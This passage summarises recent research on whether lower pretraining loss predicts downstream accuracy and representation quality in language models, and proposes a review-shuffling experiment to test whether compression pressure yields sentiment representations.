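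Some recent experiments hold more factors constant. *Logic Before Language* (2026) trained models on symbolic data before ordinary text. Three kinds of symbolic data led to similar losses on ordinary text, but average accuracy on 17 tasks was 87.4% after logical derivations, 80.3% after other formal languages and 76.8% after algorithmic data. *Beyond Perplexity* (Shivagunde, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) compared training methods that save memory by restricting the weights, and found that models with nearly the same loss differed in their activations. Both results extend Liu and colleagues' finding from artificial data to ordinary language.

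Lower loss still tends to improve accuracy on average. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) tested seven ways of altering the training text for a model with 150 million weights. All seven reduced the loss and raised average accuracy on five benchmarks. But the model with the lowest loss came second in accuracy, and the rankings by loss and by accuracy matched only weakly, partly because scores are noisy for models of this size.

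A model may also learn little from prediction that helps with a particular task. *Next Token Perception Score* (2025) compared linear probes on pretrained models with networks of the same design trained from scratch on the labeled task. The probes did better on some datasets, about the same on others and worse on the rest.

Correlations across models can disprove a simple rule, such as the idea that better compression always brings more human-like categories. But to test whether the pressure to compress produces a sentiment representation, researchers would have to change how much sentiment helps prediction and keep the rest as similar as possible. They could randomly swap sentences between favorable and unfavorable reviews of the same product. The sentences and topics would stay the same, but the opinion in one sentence would no longer help predict the next. If the compression argument is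 right, a network trained on the shuffled reviews should track sentiment within a sentence but mostly not carry it into the next.
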